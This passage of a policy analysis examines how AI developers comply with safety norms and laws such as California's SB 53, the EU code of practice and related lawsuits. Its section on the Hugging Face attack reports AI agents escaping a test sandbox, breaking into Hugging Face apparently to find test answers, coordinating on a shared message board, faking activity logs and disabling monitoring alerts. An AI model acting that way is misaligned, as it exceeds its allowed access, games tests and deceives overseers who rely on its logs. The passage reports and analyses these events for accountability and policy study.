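Outside scrutiny may be spreading. The news agency ANI reports that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. *AI #197*, a newsletter by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has since announced it will allow at least some form of this. Also in September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, which provides for external auditors. These promises are recent, and their value will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, as it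 did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

### What experts, staff and executives approve of

The best-known survey of which safety practices experts support is Schuett and colleagues' *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023). They asked 92 leading experts from AI developers, universities and civil society what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 proposed measures. About 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission third-party audits, restrict unsafe uses and red-team their models.

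The researchers chose whom to invite to the survey, and only some respondents worked for a developer, so the sample was not representative of the industry. Respondents could also approve of a measure without considering its cost or whether a company should adopt it if its rivals did not. The survey is better evidence of what experts considered good practice in 2023 than of what companies would accept from a regulator today.

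Almost every expert in the 2023 survey supported third-party audits, but only G42 and Anthropic scored above 50% for external audit in Stelling and colleagues' assessment two years later. Anthropic's framework limited the review to whether the company had followed its procedures, so the auditors would not have judged whether the safeguards worked. A law requiring full audits would fit what these experts approve of but conflict with most companies' practice.

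In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter entitled *Pacing the Frontier*. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. The list omits colleagues who disagreed, feared for their careers or never saw the letter, so the number of signatures doesn't show what share of staff agreed. The letter is even weaker evidence about investors. An anonymous survey of all technical staff at several companies would measure staff opinion far better.

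Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. Google DeepMind's chief executive has said that he would support a pause. But the proposals would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

These executives approve of a rule that applies to every company, which is different from thinking that one company should pause by itself. Similarly, pulp mills usually made large improvements only after a law required every mill to make them. An international agreement to pause might therefore fit developers' approval norms even though a pause by one company would not.

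Public statements can also be insincere. The institute's reviewers concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public about safety while their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation contradicted those reassurances. A company that wants a common rule should support a bill that contains one, so its lobbying is a useful check on its executives' statements.

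Approval also differs between companies with different business models. Mistral, which came last in the index, said the assessment did not suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so it cannot watch how people use every copy or withdraw one that proves dangerous. A duty to monitor models after release would therefore be much harder for Mistral to meet than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. A poor grade may reflect this difference as well as carelessness.

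### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition can weaken a norm even at a company that helped establish it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain an unusually clear promise. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy instead centers on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

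Anthropic had already made part of the argument for this change in the May 2025 version. It reasoned that if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk, so Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself. That year, the Frontier Model Forum also warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company if its competitors went ahead with weaker protections. On this view, a company that pauses alone loses ground to less careful rivals and does little to make the public safer.

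The argument that withholding a model may achieve little once rivals have released similar ones is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model. It is less convincing for accidents. If each company's model has its own chance of escaping human control, every additional model increases the total risk.

Critics also object to the combined effect of several companies judging their models' dangers against what already exists. Google DeepMind compares some dangers with those of "widely available" models, and Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. If one company lowers its safeguards, the others can treat the new level of danger as normal and lower theirs. Each decision might add little risk by itself, but together they could leave the public much less safe.

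The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. They called this a "moving goalpost" and argued it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute urged Anthropic to restore its pledge. Anthropic still received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, which suggests the reviewers thought its rivals' policies were weaker even after Anthropic rewrote its own.

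Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining the change at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. The explanation lets outsiders argue with the company's reasons, but it does not make the new policy stricter.

Competition may not have been the only cause. Companies may have found their original thresholds were badly chosen. New legal duties to follow a published framework also make a strict promise riskier, since breaking it can now lead to a fine. Some of the companies cited their competitors' behaviour, but a company might prefer that explanation to admitting that it no longer wanted to be bound by its promise.

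It is also unclear how far the practice norm has changed. Firm promises to pause were never common, and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed used phrases such as "may consider". A company might still pause after dropping its promise, or find a reason not to despite keeping it. But a legal duty to pause would now match the companies' own policies less closely. In 2025, such a law would have largely repeated what Anthropic had already promised. Now that Anthropic has rewritten its policy, the same law would require it to stop in situations where the policy allows it to continue.

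## Do AI developers follow the rules built on their own practices?

Until recently, a developer could ignore its own safety framework without breaking any law written for AI. California changed this with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under both SB 53 and the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, each company writes many of its own safety rules and then has to follow them.

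### How a framework becomes a legal duty

SB 53 places most of its duties on large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It must follow the framework and, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

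California legislators let companies decide the level of safety. The bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. But companies do have to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Those best practices are the industry's own norms.

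When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report with the results of its risk assessments and the role of any third parties. The report can form part of a system card, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers already publish system cards to describe new models.

Other information goes only to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if people are in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*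 (2025). The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. From 2027, the office will give the governor and legislature an anonymised annual summary, which must leave out trade secrets.

The EU's code demands more detail than SB 53 but sends most of it to the European Commission's AI Office instead of the public.

| | California's SB 53 | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|
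| Safety framework | Published | Full version to the AI Office, public summary if needed |
| Report on a new model | Published | Full version to the AI Office, public summary if needed |
| Outside evaluation | Company discloses any that took place | Required, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | To the state, usually within 15 days | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
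| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The EU's AI Act also binds companies that did not sign, and its fines could be much larger than California's. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026. A fine of 3% of $20 billion would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, so European enforcement has had little time to develop.

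New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost them up to $3 million.

### What the companies published

The leading American developers had little difficulty meeting the duty to publish frameworks, because they already had them. It is less clear whether they follow those frameworks. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

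Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines levels of risk without committing Anthropic to specific safeguards at each level. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, and two months later Anthropic removed that policy's promise to pause. A company can therefore meet SB 53 with a modest document and keep its more ambitious promises voluntary.

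Gallagher's article is not a neutral assessment, because it draws on monitoring by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter rules. However, in 2025 Stelling and colleagues also found the industry's frameworks far from complete.

Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that those for Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that Google had conducted more. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this model. If so, Google may have owed the public a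 transparency report a week earlier. If Deep Think was still running on the old model, whether Google owed a report depends on whether the update was substantial enough to require one.

xAI disregarded a much clearer threshold, although it did so before SB 53 took effect. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. It argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

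### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI faced the first prominent allegation that a company had broken California's SB 53. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

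OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests.

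The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI, which explained its reading in the safety report released with the model, should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors, but two other commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, reached the same conclusion.

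The dispute is about whether OpenAI reinterpreted its framework. If it had always read the framework this way, it may have done nothing wrong, but if it adopted the reading only when the safeguards would have delayed a release, it avoided a rule it had written itself. Internal documents from before the tests could show which happened, but outsiders do not have them. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

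Frameworks like OpenAI's also give companies a reason to find that their models are not dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But SB 53 leaves companies to measure their own models' capabilities, so any such pressure affects whether their legal duties apply.

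### How the attack on Hugging Face became public

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, took part over two and a half days.

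| Date in 2026 | Disclosure or official response |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 10 | A California official tells legislators that SB 53 did not require a report |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report |
| September 16 | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing such incidents |
| September 30 | California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
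| November 16 | The attorney general sues OpenAI |

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. The case partly resembles Acemoglu and Jackson's model, because Hugging Face could see the harmful behaviour and had strong reason to report it. Unlike a business partner in the model, though, Hugging Face was not dealing with OpenAI at the time and had to work out who was attacking it.

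OpenAI then identified itself publicly, although SB 53 apparently did not require it to. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Investigators might soon have traced the attack to OpenAI, so staying silent was risky. Like the companies that used the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, OpenAI may have expected less harm from disclosing its role than from being found out.

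Incidents that no outsider has noticed are a better test of self-policing. AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

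The public would then have heard about roughly a third of them. The rest may have been trivial, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 were losses of control the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, which would make their seriousness hard to judge.

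The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack with OpenAI's permission. They revealed that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI therefore had a say over its own examination, as did the factories in Gujarat that hired their own pollution auditors.

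A company also cannot report a breach that its own systems have hidden from it by faking logs. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

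Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
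- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured in the attack, and it did not cause catastrophic harm. The fourth category is less clear. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, the statute excludes only evaluations designed to bring out the deception in question, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The faked logs might therefore count if they also showed that the risk of catastrophe had grown. Snow gave his assessment more than two weeks before METR publicly described the logs.

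On August 22, OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap by having the law require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* presents the proposal as a reversal. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to the governor criticised fragmented regulation without naming SB 53.

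By then, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring, so the amendment would fit its new practice and impose similar costs on its rivals. The request, as Engadget quotes it, concerns monitoring and security, and would not necessarily require a company to tell the state what its monitoring found.

The EU's code seems to fit the attack better. It gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt. But one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype, and lawyers could dispute whether the code covers a model not yet on the European market.

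An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack. KQED, which reported the statement, did not specify whether those authorities included the EU's AI Office. Incident reports to the AI Office are not public, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI met this duty.

### The lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served the subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also mentions wider monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with state law. Alabama's attorney general had begun a separate inquiry in August under that state's consumer protection laws.

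Bonta's lawsuit, filed on November 16, was the first by any state over the cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models, failed to follow its internal policies and obstructed the investigation. The lawsuit's title cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still become relevant, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general.

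The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's testing and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. It could instead count each misleading statement, which might make the total far larger.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also points to its published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general. The claims are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when the lawsuit was announced.

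In November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent their models from causing harm, and cites their executives' warnings as evidence.

These cases suggest that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences even when no AI law enforces it. If a company tells the public that it tests models securely but does not, a state can treat the statement as deceptive. But companies may respond by promising less. The cases also followed an attack that made headlines. By contrast, the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex was based only on a gap between two documents and led to no announced enforcement.

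### Whether staff can report their employer

OpenAI's staff were better placed than anyone outside the company to raise the alarm between the first irregular activity in May and the attack in July. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer without those duties who noticed an escaped agent would not be protected.

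*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the law narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" may go too far, since California's general whistle-blower law protects employees the AI law doesn't cover if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. The general law helps less with conduct that is dangerous but legal.

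Even a safety researcher who qualifies for protection has to judge whether the law covers a particular report. SB 53 protects reports about a violation of the law or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. State officials decided that the Hugging Face attack itself was not reportable. A researcher who had seen only the warning signs in May could hardly have been sure that the law would protect a report about them.

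Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue for a court order, such as one to stop the retaliation, and for lawyers' fees, but not for damages for a ruined career, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). In Acemoglu and Jackson's extended model, people who would suffer personally for reporting tolerate larger breaches before they report.

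The law's anonymous internal channel may be more useful, because large developers must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and brief their directors every quarter. But an employee can't easily stay anonymous if only a few people could have known about the problem.

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in September over safety. Signing a letter with many colleagues is much safer than reporting a particular breach by one's employer, so the letter does not show that staff would report one. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about reports from protected employees, which should give the first indication of whether they use the law.

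### Whether the rules ask for too little

Developers could put up little resistance to a law because it requires almost nothing of them. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, says that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. If so, widespread compliance would not show whether norms influence developers, since a company could comply without changing its conduct.

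The objection is strongest for the duty to publish and weaker for the duty to follow published plans, because even a plan that a company chose itself can become expensive when it delays a release. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose from this second duty. SB 53 also requires incident reports and regular summaries of internal risks, which companies did not previously owe the state. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether companies file them willingly, reluctantly or not at all.

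Critics also argue that the industry shaped the law to suit itself. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. The law lacks the mandatory audits in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. If lobbying removed the provisions companies disliked, the remaining rules would fit industry norms for that reason.

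Yet the industry did not write the bill. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the bill's transparency rules to an expert group convened by the governor. Wiener, the bill's author, has also argued that companies' opposition shows the law is "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But companies could equally have opposed a law that was already easy to comply with because they wanted it to be easier. The history fits a limited form of capture, in which others proposed the rules and companies influenced which ones survived.

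Some experts defend the law's flexibility. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards but objects to companies writing their own. She points to American accounting, where an independent board sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. Some people who worked on the report later joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, which shows how small this group of experts is but not that companies influenced their conclusions. If the law's purpose is to gather evidence, its failure to inform the state about the Hugging Face attack is more serious than the thinness of any framework. The state learned about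 the attack, one of the year's most important AI incidents, from public announcements.

Supporters can reply that a legal duty at least stops a company from quietly dropping a practice. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks without fully explaining why. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish its reasons for any material change to its framework, and it risks a penalty if it doesn't follow the framework.

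The protection covers only what a company puts in its legal framework, and it does not stop the company from openly dropping a commitment. Anthropic publicly explained why it was giving up its promise to pause, so a duty to give reasons would not have prevented that change. Companies that published their first legal frameworks around January 2026 must review them by early 2027. Researchers can then compare the versions to see which commitments the companies dropped and what reasons they gave.

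## Which AI rules have met resistance, and was norm conflict the cause?

California passed SB 53 only after its governor vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill that several leading developers opposed. Companies have resisted other AI rules too, in very different ways.

| Rule | Main demand | Resistance | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Prevent catastrophes or face penalties | Lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Google and investors | Vetoed in 2024 |
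| EU code of practice | Follow detailed measures on transparency, copyright and safety | Meta refused to sign, xAI signed one chapter | Both still have to obey the AI Act |
| California's AB 2013 | Publish a summary of training data | xAI sued | In force, appeal undecided |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Audit hiring tools for bias | Few employers posted audits | In force, poorly enforced |
| State AI laws in general | Varies | Campaign spending, lobbying for a federal override | No override passed by Congress |

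Companies may resist a rule because it conflicts with industry norms, but also because it is expensive, exposes trade secrets, is legally unclear or comes from a state instead of Congress. If nobody enforces the rule, they may ignore it.

### California's SB 1047

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reports that they also had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes and send the attorney general a statement of compliance. If a violation caused serious harm, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a repeat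 violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, a first fine could reach $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and supported federal regulation instead. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill could slow progress and cause companies to leave California, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they might be liable for what other people did with them. Google and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also opposed the bill.

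But the industry was divided. Anthropic asked for amendments in July. After legislators made many of them, its chief executive told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said California should probably pass it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading developers, including some whose employers opposed the bill, signed a letter supporting it.

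Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous (The Hill). He also thought its strict requirements could burden California's AI companies (Michigan Public, 2024). Eight of California's representatives in Congress had also intervened, an unusual move according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). It is therefore unclear how much the companies' opposition contributed to the veto.

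Supporters claimed the bill fit existing norms. Wiener said it asked large developers "to do what they’ve already committed to doing", according to Techyes' *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. Thezvi's commentary *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* likewise argued that it mostly required companies to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. But developers had promised only to test their models and publish safety frameworks. They had not agreed to pay penalties if their precautions failed, and few used independent auditors, although almost every expert in the 2023 survey approved of audits.

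If norm conflict caused the opposition, companies should have objected mainly to liability, audits and the shutdown requirement. Meta did focus on liability. OpenAI's main complaint was that a state should not make the rules. Wiener replied that the company's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. OpenAI may have disliked the provisions too and found it easier to argue about who should regulate.

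SB 53 is a rough test of whether norm conflict caused the resistance to SB 1047, because it kept the earlier bill's safety plan but dropped its liability, shutdown and audit duties. Senator Scott Wiener described both bills as codifying voluntary commitments. This time Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called the new law a positive step. The more favorable response fits the norm account, but the dropped duties were also the most expensive and legally risky, so a company that cared only about cost would have reacted the same way.

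### Refusals to sign the EU code

The European Commission received the final code of practice in July 2025. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three.

Meta signed none of the code's chapters. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

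Both companies now have to find another way to show that they comply with the AI Act, whereas the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Refusing to sign was therefore an odd choice for a company that only wanted to minimise its compliance costs.

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is somewhat plausible. The code turns the Act's general duties into specific promises, and signatories may find it harder to argue later that the Act requires less. A company that expects to dispute the law's meaning might prefer not to endorse the Commission's interpretation. But the companies that signed accepted the same risk, including Google, which had its own concerns about copyright and trade secrets.

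xAI's partial signature gives better evidence of what it objected to. AI developers commonly trained models on copyrighted works without the owners' permission and disclosed little about their data. The copyright chapter conflicts with that practice much more than the safety chapter conflicts with developers' practice on safety. Yet most leading American developers had similar practices and still signed.

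Meta's refusal is harder to explain. Meta had already published a safety framework, so the basic idea of the safety chapter was not new to it. It releases models that anyone can download, which makes some of the code's duties difficult to meet, but so does Mistral. Mistral is also far smaller and had not published the framework it promised in connection with the Seoul summit, so it had more reason than Meta to refuse, whether over cost or over conflict with its existing practices.

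Mistral signed despite its objections to the regulation. That same month, its chief executive joined the heads of more than 40 European companies in asking the EU to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral may have signed because it depends on European customers and governments more than Meta does, which would fit Oliver's prediction that organisations conform more when they depend on those making the demand.

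### xAI's lawsuit over training data

xAI's objection to disclosing its data also led to a lawsuit in California. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians, including systems released since January 2022. The summary has to address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists. They include who owns the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material.

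xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, which would violate the First Amendment, and taking its property without compensation. It also argues that the law is too vague.

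In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He considered the summaries commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than political speech. He also criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the appeal judges appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on November 18 (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). They had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so a ruling would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

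OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. xAI also published one. According to Popular AI, OpenAI and xAI list only broad categories of data, such as public material from the internet and data from users. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found Google's statement brief and vague and Anthropic's the most detailed, but they considered none of the statements specific enough.

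AB 2013 asks only for a "high-level summary", so a thin summary does not prove symbolic compliance. Shen and colleagues blame part of the problem on a gap between what such laws are meant to achieve and what they require. An author checking whether a developer used a particular book needs a way to search the dataset, but AB 2013 does not require one. Outsiders also cannot easily check a summary by testing the model, because a model may have learned from a text without ever reproducing it.

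The summaries weaken xAI's trade-secret claim, because a rival would learn little from the fact that xAI used public internet data. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but xAI had not explained how its datasets differed from its competitors'.

xAI has a better argument about what the state might demand later. The law says that summaries are not limited to the twelve topics, and one of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A company could reasonably sue to settle this even if its current summary cost almost nothing to write. It might also fear that a more detailed list would help copyright owners sue it.

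Norm conflict does not explain why only xAI sued, because secrecy about training data is common across the industry. It could help explain why several companies published so little, but AB 2013's vague wording may be enough to explain that, especially since the law contains no penalty of its own. According to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the attorney general would have to enforce it through California's unfair competition law and had not done so by January 2026.

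### Silence over hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, applies to employers rather than AI developers. Employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates about the tool, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains.

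For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the employers without an audit were breaking the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because a missing document doesn't show whether an employer complied.

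A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that weak enforcement was a major cause. The city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters never reached the department.

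Becker's deterrence formula predicts this result. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use can count as a separate violation, but the fines matter little if the city rarely looks for violations. Publishing an audit can be riskier than withholding it, because a poor result could help rejected candidates sue for discrimination.

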